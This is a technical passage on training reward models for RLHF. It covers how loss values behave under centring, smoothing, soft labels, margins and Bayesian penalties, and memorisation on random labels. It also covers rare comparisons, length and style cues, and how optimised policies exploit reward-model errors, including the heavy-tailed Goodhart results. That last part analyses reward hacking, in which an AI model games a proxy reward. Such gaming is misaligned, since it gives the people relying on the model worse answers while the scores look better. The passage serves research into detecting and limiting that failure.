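A developer could instead add (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. A pretrained network's parameters are not zero, so this total would start above 0.693 and the penalty would have a nonzero gradient from the first step. The total could then fall because the parameters were shrinking, which would remove some of what the network had learned in pretraining, even while the preference loss rose.

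The preference loss doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores. Score centring does, by adding a penalty proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. The recommended coefficient in TRL is 0.01, but the penalty is off by default. EasyDeL, another open-source library, adds the penalty to the preference loss and records the total as the loss. Suppose both answers in every pair start with a score of 5. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × 10² = 1, so the total starts at 1.693. Subtracting 5 from every score lowers the total to 0.693 without making the reward model any better at ranking the answers.

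For separate pairs, the total loss can still approach zero with centring, because scores such as 4 and −4 have a large margin and sum to zero. But if annotators rank three answers A, B and C, all three pairs can sum to zero only if every score is zero. With a coefficient of 0.01, the lowest possible total loss is about 0.093, reached when A and C are nearly 3 points on either side of B.

Label smoothing replaces the recorded choice with a less certain target. With smoothing of 0.1, the preferred answer has a target probability of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss for a pair with margin m becomes log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.1m, which equals ln 2 at a margin of zero. Its minimum is 0.325, the entropy of a 90/10 split, which it reaches when the model predicts 90%, at a margin of about 2.2. Some implementations divide the 0.1 equally between the two answers, which makes the target 0.95 and the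 minimum 0.199. TRL's configuration includes a smoothing setting, but the older source code has no smoothing in its loss function, so the setting may have no effect in that version.

Soft labels work in a similar way, but each target is the share of annotators who preferred the first answer. If three out of four preferred it, the target is 0.75 and the loss on that pair can't go below 0.562. With a single recorded choice per pair, a large network could memorise the choices and bring its training loss close to zero, but soft labels prevent this by including the disagreement in the target.

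A required margin, such as the rating that Wang and colleagues subtracted inside the sigmoid, raises the starting loss. If the required margin is 1, equal scores give a loss of log(1 + e), or 1.313. The loss falls to 0.693 when the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, where the ordinary loss would be 0.313. In TRL, the required margin can differ from pair to pair, for example when it is the difference between two quality ratings. The starting loss is then an average that depends on the dataset.

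In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train a reward model for role-playing chatbots. The required margin depends on how much better the network predicts the text of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. They also add an ordinary language-modelling loss so that the network keeps its ability to write in character. If the required margin starts at 0.5 on every pair and the language-modelling term contributes 0.2, the total loss starts at 1.17. It can then fall because the network predicts text better, even if its scores don't improve. The full method, which also gathers extra training data, ranked answers 13% better than a conventional Bradley-Terry model, but comparing the two models' training losses would not have shown this.

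Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which adds noise to the margins. When the margin is near zero, this raises the expected training loss by about one eighth of the noise's variance. Evaluation normally uses the whole network, so the validation loss can be lower than the training loss for this reason alone. TRL disables dropout by default, and EasyDeL's *reward config* recommends disabling it for reward models.

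Early stopping adds nothing to the loss and ends training before the model overfits. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that several passes over the comparisons quickly led to overfitting and a clearly worse validation loss, so the team made only one. TRL makes three passes by default, so its training loss can be lower than the loss from a single pass without the reward model being any better on new pairs.

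### A penalty on certainty

Some objectives have a different starting value and limit because the network must output more than a score. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model that reads a few example comparisons before it judges a new pair. Its output describes a distribution over z, the probability that people with the same preferences would choose the first answer.

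The distribution is a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. The network gives each answer a utility score u and a confidence score s. For a preferred answer with scores u₁ and s₁ and a rejected answer with scores u₂ and s₂,

μ = σ(u₁ − u₂)

τ = log(1 + exp(s₁)) + log(1 + exp(s₂)) + 1

The mean μ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and τ controls how tightly the distribution concentrates around it. The loss is

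−E[log z] + λ · KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

The first term rewards high probabilities for the recorded choice. The second penalises certainty, using the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, which is unrelated to the KL divergence between policies. In the main version, the researchers divide λ by the number of example comparisons, so the penalty weakens as the network is trained on more of them.

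If all four scores start at zero, μ is 0.5 and τ is about 2.39. The first term is then about 0.94. This is higher than ln 2 because the term averages the loss over many possible values of z, and the loss is very high when z is low. The penalty adds only about 0.01λ. A developer who expected this loss to start at 0.693 would therefore wrongly suspect an error.

Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for each pair has a single minimum, where

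μ = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ) and τ = 2 + 1/λ

With these values, the lowest possible loss is λ · ln(1 + 1/λ), where λ already includes any division by the number of examples.

| λ | Predicted probability at the minimum | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.549 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.693 |

With λ = 1, the lowest possible loss is exactly ln 2, or about 0.693, and the reward model that reaches it predicts every recorded choice with a probability of two thirds. Under the ordinary loss, the same value corresponds to guessing at random.

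The experiments used penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 divided by the number of examples. With all three, the average predicted probability of the recorded choice rose during training, and it ended higher when the penalty was weaker, as the theory predicts. The penalty also improved calibration. On a safety dataset with 32 example comparisons, a fixed penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.14, and a penalty that weakens with more examples reduced it to 0.10. The predicted probabilities can therefore be more accurate even when the limit on the loss is higher.

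The researchers also conclude that their theorem guarantees that reward model overoptimisation is prevented. They mean that the predicted probability on the training comparisons doesn't approach 1. The theorem assumes that the network can choose μ and τ freely for each pair, and it doesn't limit the scores of answers that a policy might write later. It therefore doesn't rule out overoptimisation during policy training.

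### What the fall is evidence of

If the total loss falls on the same pairs, the optimiser has found parameters that fit its objective better than the initial ones. To check whether the model now predicts people's choices better, a developer can compute the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the same held-out pairs before and after training, with dropout off and without penalties, smoothing or required margins. Library defaults may not do this. The older TRL code uses the same loss function for training and evaluation, so any required margin in the evaluation data also raises the validation loss.

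Even a real improvement in the ordinary loss is weak evidence about the final language model. The InstructGPT team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, although they noted that 175-billion-parameter ones might reach a lower validation loss. They chose the smaller size because the larger models were less stable to train and took far more compute to use, and in preliminary experiments the smaller ones produced equally strong language models.

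The fall in loss happens before policy training, so it is not a sign of reward hacking. It also doesn't show whether a policy could exploit the reward model. In the one-weight example with λ = 0.1, the total loss falls to 0.312 whether the feature is the soundness of the sleep advice or the presence of bullet points.

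## Does a low training loss show that the reward model has learned the preferences?

A reward model's training loss can fall because the model has found features that explain people's choices in general, or because it has memorised the particular choices in its training set. The loss alone does not show which has happened, since it falls even when the labels are random.

### How far the loss falls on random labels

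Suppose a developer replaces every recorded choice with a coin toss and then trains only the scoring layer, which has d weights, on n pairs. No reward model can have an expected loss below 0.693 on new pairs labeled this way. But the tosses never cancel out exactly on the training pairs, so the weights can fit the remaining imbalance and bring the training loss below 0.693.

To see how much, let z be the features of the preferred answer minus the features of the rejected one, so that a pair's margin is w·z. Near w = 0, the average loss is approximately

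L(w) ≈ ln 2 − ½ w·z̄ + ⅛ wᵀSw

where z̄ is the average of z and S is the average of zzᵀ. The minimum is at w = 2S⁻¹z̄, where the loss is ½ z̄ᵀS⁻¹z̄ below ln 2. With random labels, z̄ᵀS⁻¹z̄ is d/n on average, so the expected fall is d/(2n). On new pairs with new coin tosses, the middle term averages to zero and the last term adds d/(2n). The validation loss therefore rises by about as much as the training loss falls.

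With 4,096 features and 50,000 pairs, the training loss falls by about 0.04, to about 0.652, and the validation loss rises by about the same amount, to about 0.734. Ranking accuracy on the training pairs reaches about 61%, which a developer could easily mistake for modest progress on a noisy dataset. With a million pairs, the training loss would fall by only 0.002. But developers usually train the whole network, not just its last layer, which gives it far more ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

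### Perfect fits and growing scores

The approximation is inaccurate when n is not much larger than d, because the scoring layer can then rank every training pair as labelled. To do this, w must satisfy w·z > 0 for every pair, which gives n inequalities in d unknowns. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that 2d random inequalities in d unknowns have a solution with probability one half.

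Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Let C(n, d) be the number of ways to label n pairs that some choice of weights ranks perfectly, and add one more pair. If some perfect set of weights gives the new pair a margin of exactly zero, a tiny change can make that margin positive or negative, so either label will do. Otherwise only one label works. Requiring a zero margin uses up one of the d dimensions, so C(n, d − 1) of the labellings allow both options, and

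C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

Solving this and dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings shows that random labels allow a perfect ranking with the same probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than d heads. The formula assumes that any d of the feature differences are linearly independent. For d = 4,096, this probability falls from 98% with 8,000 pairs to 50% with 8,192 and about 1% with 8,400. Labels that follow a pattern are easier to fit. In the example from the previous section, a single weight ranks any number of pairs perfectly.

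Ranking every training pair correctly may determine very little about how to rank new pairs. Cover calls a new case ambiguous if some solutions that fit the training data perfectly put it in one class and some put it in the other. By the same counting argument, with 8,192 randomly labelled pairs and 4,096 features, a new pair is ambiguous about 98% of the time, even when a perfect ranking exists.

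Once the scoring layer ranks every training pair correctly, doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss again, so no finite set of weights minimises the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on such data makes the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this solution as the separator with the largest normalised distance to the closest examples. The process is slow. In the one-weight example, the weight eventually grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so training for ten times as long divides the loss by ten but adds only 2.3 to the margin.

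Soudry and colleagues conclude that further training can help even after the training error reaches zero and while the validation loss is rising. As scores grow, the validation loss can rise without any change in rankings, because each wrongly ranked pair adds more to the loss. In the earlier ten-pair example, multiplying reward model A's scores by 50 instead of 10 raises its loss from 0.327 to 1.00.

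A reward model that fits noisy labels perfectly has also fitted the annotators' mistakes. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which by the earlier calculation puts the noise floor between about 0.38 and 0.45. A training loss of 0.2 on such labels would suggest memorisation, since no general rule could predict the choices that well. A loss at or above the floor doesn't rule out memorisation, because a reward model could miss half of the real pattern and memorise just enough noise to bring its loss down to the floor.

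### One pass or several

The usual defence against overfitting is to train on each comparison only once, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that a reward model can overfit even in a single pass. InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine answers per prompt, so each answer appeared in up to eight comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model trained on the same answer up to eight times in one pass and overfitted. Keeping all of a prompt's comparisons in one batch element prevented this and gave much better validation accuracy and loss.

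Cohere found in 2025 that its reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. It therefore trained in two stages on different data. The first was one pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality comparisons and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high. Cohere used soft labels, with a target of 0.999 for its most reliable pairs and 0.5 for reliable ties. Even a target of 0.999 stops the scores from growing without limit, because the loss on such a pair is lowest when its two scores differ by about 6.9.

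*RewardBench 2* (2025), however, found that training for more than one pass sometimes improved accuracy and did not inherently harm later uses of the reward model. Several of its better models were trained this way.

These findings may be compatible, since the best number of passes probably depends on the data and the learning rate, and the loss can get worse without the rankings getting worse. Similarly, in InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reward modelling, the validation loss got worse after one pass. The team still trained for 16 passes because more passes improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. One pass is a sensible default for a reward model, but a developer with held-out comparisons can test whether a second one helps.

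### Rare comparisons

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the problem to rare comparisons. Its example is a bandit, a simple decision problem in which each option, or arm, has its own reward. The true reward is 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arms 2 and 3. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of arm 1 with arm 2 but only one of arm 1 with arm 3.

Arm 1 beats either of the others with probability σ(1), or 0.73. A thousand comparisons are enough to estimate its lead over arm 2 quite well. But arm 3 is compared with arm 1 only once, and it has a 0.27 chance of winning. If it does, no other data limits arm 3's score, so the loss keeps falling as that score rises further above arm 1's, without bound. A policy trained hard on these scores will choose arm 3 and get a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

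The mistake barely changes the average training loss. The single comparison contributes 0.0007 to the average at the start and almost nothing at the end, while the other thousand keep the loss near 0.58. The mistake would also be hard to detect with new comparisons in the same proportions, because with arm 3 ahead by 10 points, the expected validation loss is only about 0.007 above the noise floor.

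If the amount of data grows without limit while the proportion of each comparison stays fixed, the fitted scores converge to the true rewards. But for any fixed dataset size above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-armed bandit in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores have an expected loss on new comparisons that exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. Preference data for language models may look more like the bandit's rare comparison than its common one. However, a reward model can draw on similar answers elsewhere in the data, which a table with a separate score for each arm cannot do.

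Their analysis also suggests why stopping early works. If all the scores start equal, the first gradient step changes each arm's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example, that difference is about 460 for arm 1, −460 for arm 2, and either 1 or −1 for arm 3. Arm 1 gets the highest score whichever way arm 3's single comparison went. But arm 3 scores far above arm 2, although the two are equally good.

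The proposed remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing, is meant to allow more passes over the data. After each pass, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's current prediction. In the neural-network experiments, the prediction had a weight of 0.7. If a recorded choice starts with a label of 1 and the model gives it a probability of 60% after the first pass, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The scores for common comparisons approach the right values before the labels change much, while the labels for rare comparisons drift towards 0.5 before the scores move far.

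Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They relabelled the pairs with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which also supplied the gold reward, and fitted reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the ordinary loss, the fitted models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while with smoothing the test loss kept falling. The researchers then used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method to train a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model showed overoptimisation within a few thousand steps, while with smoothing the gold reward kept rising. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two methods' reward models differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the policies still differed substantially in gold reward.

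These results support the method more than they support Zhu and colleagues' claim that rare comparisons are the root cause of both overfitting and overoptimisation. They acknowledge that bias may contribute too. Their gold model generated labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the labels contained random noise but no consistent errors relative to the gold reward. If human annotators consistently overvalue bullet points, smoothing the labels will not correct that bias. The method also relies on stopping training in time, because if it ran indefinitely, it could settle only where all the scores are equal. A variant without this defect performed worse in preliminary experiments.

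### Near-identical answers

A low average can also hide poor learning on pairs whose answers are nearly the same. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of a pair's gradient depends on how far apart the network represents the two answers, as well as on how wrong its prediction is. For the scoring layer, the length of the gradient is exactly

(1 − σ(m)) × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

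where m is the margin and h₁ and h₂ are the network's final internal states for the preferred and rejected answers. For the rest of the network, they derive an upper bound of the same form, on the assumption that the network's response changes smoothly between the two answers.

The effect on the margin is larger still. The margin is the product of the weights and h₁ − h₂, so a small step along a pair's own gradient in the scoring layer changes its margin in proportion to the squared distance between h₁ and h₂. If that distance is a tenth as large, the margin changes a hundredth as much.

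One of their examples contains two functions for finding the largest prime factor of n that differ by a single letter. The correct one checks whether a candidate factor j is prime, while the faulty one checks n. A refusal and a harmful answer are usually far apart. Among RewardBench's four categories, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients. When the researchers grouped pairs with similar margins, gradients still grew with distance within each group.

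Suppose that 80% of the training pairs have reached a margin of 3, while the other 20%, in which the two responses are nearly identical, still have a margin of zero. The average loss is 0.178, which looks like a good fit, yet the reward model gives a correct program and a subtly broken one the same score.

The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of a running average of the distances to that pair's distance. Xie and colleagues trained reward models from two small language models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, making one pass over the data. The table shows the reward models' percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

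| Base model and training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

In a check with five random seeds and half as much data, the reasoning gain was 5.2 ± 2.1 points, and safety accuracy hardly changed. Best-of-n selection with NormBT also produced answers with a higher gold reward, for n up to 402. The researchers did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

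Their results also complicate the case for soft labels, because ordinary label smoothing, which weakens the training signal on every pair, lowered average accuracy for both base models. NormBT has the opposite risk, because it gives extra weight to pairs whose answers are close together. Two answers may be close because neither is better, in which case the label is nearly random and the extra weight encourages memorisation. Xie and colleagues therefore warn that noisy or near-duplicate pairs need careful handling. Such pairs are less common in their datasets, which were curated.

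### What training loss is good for

Training loss is most useful for detecting failure. If it stays near 0.693 on reasonably careful human labels, the learning rate may be too low, or the software may be cutting off answers before they differ. Cover's result provides a quick test. When there are no more pairs than features, some set of weights ranks every pair correctly whatever the labels, barring exact coincidences. A network with 4,096 features, trained for many passes with regularisation off, should therefore bring the loss on 100 pairs close to zero. If it doesn't, the set-up probably has a fault.

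On a full dataset, a training loss well above the noise floor can indicate underfitting, although preferences that form cycles also raise the loss. Some serious errors don't affect the training loss. If someone accidentally swapped the preferred and rejected answers throughout the dataset, the loss would fall as usual, and the reward model would learn to favour the worse answers.

During the first pass over the data, the training loss can also measure generalisation. Software normally computes the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the parameters, so the model has not yet trained on those pairs. Their average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the model's current loss on held-out pairs from the same source. In the coin-toss example, the training loss would average at least 0.693 throughout the first pass, and the false improvement would appear only from the second. A sudden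 drop at the start of the second pass is a sign of memorisation.

The estimate works only if the batches are a random sample and the pairs are new. InstructGPT's shuffled comparisons broke the second condition, because later batches contained answers that the network had already trained on. Dropout and penalties added to the loss also distort the estimate. An average over the whole pass includes losses from early, poorly trained versions of the model, so the last part of the curve gives a better but noisier estimate of the finished model's loss.

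New pairs from the same source normally come from the same annotators, and a reward model may also learn the habits those annotators share. The InstructGPT team tested this by dividing its annotators into five groups and training reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy.

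## Why can a policy exploit a reward model whose validation loss is low?

The validation loss averages over held-out comparisons, so each kind of answer counts in proportion to how often it appears in them. Optimisation moves the policy towards the answers with the highest scores, however rare those were in the comparisons. A reward model can therefore have a low average loss and still have faults that a policy will exploit.

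Some of these faults lower the validation loss, because the reward model relies on a cue, such as length or formatting, that tends to go with preferred answers in both the training and validation data. Others are errors on answers so rare in the validation data that they barely change the average loss.

### Cues that training and validation data share

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from earlier work showing that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. If the share is 60%, a reward model that could distinguish answers only by which was longer could score the longer one 0.41 higher, predict its win with 60% probability, and reach a loss of 0.673, which is 0.02 below ln 2. Held-out pairs from the same source have the same 60% share, so the validation loss falls by the same amount. A developer who keeps the checkpoint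 with the lowest validation loss will tend to keep one that uses length as a cue.

The harm this does depends on why people tend to prefer longer answers. Gao and colleagues describe two possibilities. Informative answers may be both longer and better, in which case padding an answer raises its score without improving it. Or extra length may improve answers within the range the training data cover but not beyond it, in which case the policy makes real gains before it starts to exploit the reward model. They also report that optimised policies in other OpenAI experiments wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

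The RM-Bench benchmark separates style from correctness. Each of its 1,327 prompts comes with right and wrong answers in three styles: short text, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. The right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in the Easy comparisons, matches its style in the Normal ones, and is less elaborate in the Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

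Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset. They then retrained it on the same pairs with different weights. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| RM-Bench comparisons | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 |
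| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| Overall | 66.9 | 66.4 |

After ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on chat prompts was 73.2% when both responses had the same style. It fell below chance, to 29.9%, on the Hard comparisons, where the worse response had the style that the model tends to score higher.

To find the new weights, the researchers estimated how extra weight on each training pair would change the loss on each group of RM-Bench comparisons. They solved for the weights that would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2.

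The two reward models have almost the same overall accuracy, but the gap between Easy and Hard is 45 points for the first and 17 for the second. Training on the same comparisons can therefore produce reward models that rely on style to very different degrees, and average accuracy doesn't show the difference. The first model would probably do better on held-out pairs from the original dataset, because ordinary training directly minimises the loss on that distribution.

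Removing the length cue also hurt accuracy on RM-Bench's harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the right response is an answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Easy accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer was preferred to a short refusal. The reweighting had reduced the influence of these pairs, and restoring their normal weight cut the fall from 44 points to 13. Length can therefore be a reasonable guide on some kinds of prompt even though it misleads on others.

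The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about exploitation. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted their second benchmark, RewardBench 2, while tuning the method. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%. They also leave the effect on a trained policy to future work. Still, better data can remove much of the shortcut. In a comparison they reproduce, a later Skywork reward model trained on a set of 40 million pairs scores 93.5% on the Hard comparisons.

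### Errors too rare to affect the average

Suppose one type of answer, perhaps a string of unusual tokens, has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference policy. Annotators always judge it worse than the alternative, but the reward model scores it 8 and every other answer 0.

If both answers in each comparison come from the reference policy, about 0.0002 of the pairs contain exactly one faulty answer. The loss on such a pair is log(1 + e⁸), or 8.0, so the error adds 0.0002 × 8.0 = 0.0016 nats to the validation loss. A validation set of 10,000 pairs would contain about two such pairs. If the loss on individual pairs has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.005, about three times the increase in loss from the error.

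Optimisation makes the faulty answer far more common. Under the exponential formula for the optimal policy, a KL penalty with β = 1 multiplies its odds by e⁸, or 2,981. The policy then produces it with probability

0.0001 × 2,981 / (0.0001 × 2,981 + 0.9999) ≈ 23%

With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e¹⁶, and the policy produces the faulty answer 99.9% of the time. Best-of-n selects a faulty answer whenever at least one of the n samples is faulty. This happens on 0.16% of prompts with n = 16 and on 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) with n = 10,000.

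The higher a faulty answer scores, the rarer it can be under the reference policy and still become common after training. If it scores s points higher than the alternatives, a policy with β = 1 produces it half the time when its probability under the reference policy is 1/(1 + eˢ).

| Lead of the faulty answer | Reference probability at which it takes over half the policy's answers | Addition to validation loss |
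|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.0054 |
| 12 | 0.0000061 | 0.00015 |
| 16 | 0.00000011 | 0.0000036 |

The last column shrinks roughly as 2s·e⁻ˢ. No matter how close to the noise floor a developer requires the validation loss to be, some error can pass the test and still affect half of the policy's answers. A stronger penalty changes the figures but not the conclusion, because for any fixed β a high enough score will outweigh the penalty.

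The true reward of the best available policy minus that of the chosen one is usually called regret. A low average error guarantees low regret only if something limits how much more common optimisation can make an answer.

Best-of-n makes any type of answer at most n times as likely to appear, because it draws only n answers. Let ε be the average absolute difference between the score and the gold reward over the reference policy's answers. On average, the selected answer's score can exceed its gold reward by at most nε, and the score of the answer that the gold reward would have chosen from the same n samples can be too low by at most nε. Best-of-n therefore loses at most 2nε of gold reward on average compared with selection by the gold reward. With ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.4 points for n = 4 but 1,000 points for n = 10,000, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

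Limiting the range of scores has a similar effect for a KL-penalised policy. If all the scores for a prompt lie within a range R, no answer can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely. This bound is 7.4 when R = 2 and β = 1, but about 10³⁵ when R = 8 and β = 0.1.

A direct cap on the KL divergence limits how often the policy can produce rare answers. If the faulty type has a reference probability of 0.0001, the policy can produce it at most 2.3% of the time under a cap of 0.1 nats, and about 16% of the time under a cap of 1 nat. The cap therefore keeps most answers from being faulty, but it doesn't limit how much proxy reward the policy can gain from the few that are.

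### Selection on noise

Not all errors are hidden in rare answers. Suppose that every score equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. The highest-scoring answers will tend to have both a high gold reward and favourable noise, so their scores overstate their quality. Gao and colleagues give the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward s as

E[gold | s] = E[gold] + (s − E[gold] − E[noise]) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

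When the gold reward is normally distributed, the formula is exact if the noise is also normally distributed and approximate if the noise stays within a narrow range.

If both averages are zero, the gold reward has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25, then the fraction is 0.8. An answer with a proxy reward of 3 has an expected gold reward of 2.4, and an answer with a proxy reward of 5 has an expected gold reward of 4. The expected gap between the two rewards grows from 0.6 to 1, but the expected gold reward never falls as the proxy reward rises.

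Noise of this kind therefore explains disappointing gains but cannot explain overoptimisation. The gold reward did eventually fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that some other effect must be involved. They mainly suspect answers outside the range of the training data.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether the noise is heavy-tailed matters a great deal. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, so extreme values are not very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

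The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, while keeping the relative probabilities of all answers on each side of the threshold the same. The average reward rises by at least about c, because the policy gets more than t with probability c/t. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, which cancels the t in the denominator. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero. The table compares a power-law tail, where P(reward > t) = t⁻³, with an exponential tail, where P(reward > t) = e⁻ᵗ, using c = 10 for both.

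| Threshold t | Share of answers above it under the new policy | KL in nats, power-law tail | KL in nats, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

The average proxy reward rises by about 15 in the power-law case and 10 in the exponential case. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy on all but one answer in a million. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average can therefore hardly change, and the whole gain in proxy reward comes from error. Validation would not reveal the problem: with the power-law tail, all the errors above 1,000 together would add only about 0.000003 to the loss.

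These policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together. They think the danger is greater when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy at the cap can raise that reward further by making its rare exploits more extreme and giving up some quality elsewhere to stay within the cap.

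They also prove a positive result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit. The exponential formula shows why. Writing V for the gold reward and X for the error, the policy multiplies each answer's probability by

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy improves the gold reward exactly as if the reward model had no error, provided the average of each factor is finite. In the example with normal noise, the average gold reward is 1/β and the average proxy reward is 1.25/β. Their ratio is 0.8, which matches the ratio in Gao and colleagues' formula.

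This result requires the error to be independent of the gold reward, not just to average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the gold reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a gold reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Almost all answers with a proxy reward above 6 come from that middle range, because an error of 5 or 6 is far more common than a gold reward of 6. Kwa and colleagues state that the average gold reward approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but with these distributions it approaches 1. In either case, the gold reward stops improving while the proxy reward continues to rise.

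To find out whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B-chat and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. The best token sequence from an adversarial search scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was extremely improbable under the language model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

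This is moderately good evidence against heavy tails in the models they tested, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. It also suggests that overoptimisation, which Gao and colleagues observed with their own reward models, does not require heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, meaning that text with an undeservedly high score also tends to be worse. Bounding the score would rule out the heavy-tailed failure but would not prevent overoptimisation caused by this dependence.

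### When low error does limit the damage

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give conditions under which accurate predictions on the comparisons do limit regret. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the Bradley-Terry formula generates the labels. A reward model then only has to estimate the weights.

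As in the calculation for random labels, let z be the difference in features between the two answers in a pair, and S the average of zzᵀ. If Δ is the error in the fitted weights, the average squared error in the margins is ΔᵀSΔ. The researchers prove that its square root shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) as the number of comparisons n grows, so the reward model becomes accurate on pairs like those in the data.

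Now let a be the average difference in features between a policy's answers and some baseline. The reward model's error about the policy's advantage over the baseline is Δ·a, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

|Δ·a| ≤ √(ΔᵀSΔ) × √(aᵀS⁻¹a)

The first factor measures the error on the comparisons. The second, the coverage term, measures how far the policy moves in directions that the comparisons rarely test, and it does not depend on the fitted weights.

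Suppose one feature is the soundness of the advice, which differs by 1 in every pair, and another is the presence of unusual tokens, which differs by 1 in one pair out of 10,000. The two are uncorrelated. The coverage term is 1 for a policy that raises soundness by 1, and 100 for a policy that raises the unusual-token feature by 1. If the typical margin error is 0.05, the reward model can be wrong by at most 0.05 about the first policy but by as much as 5 about the second.

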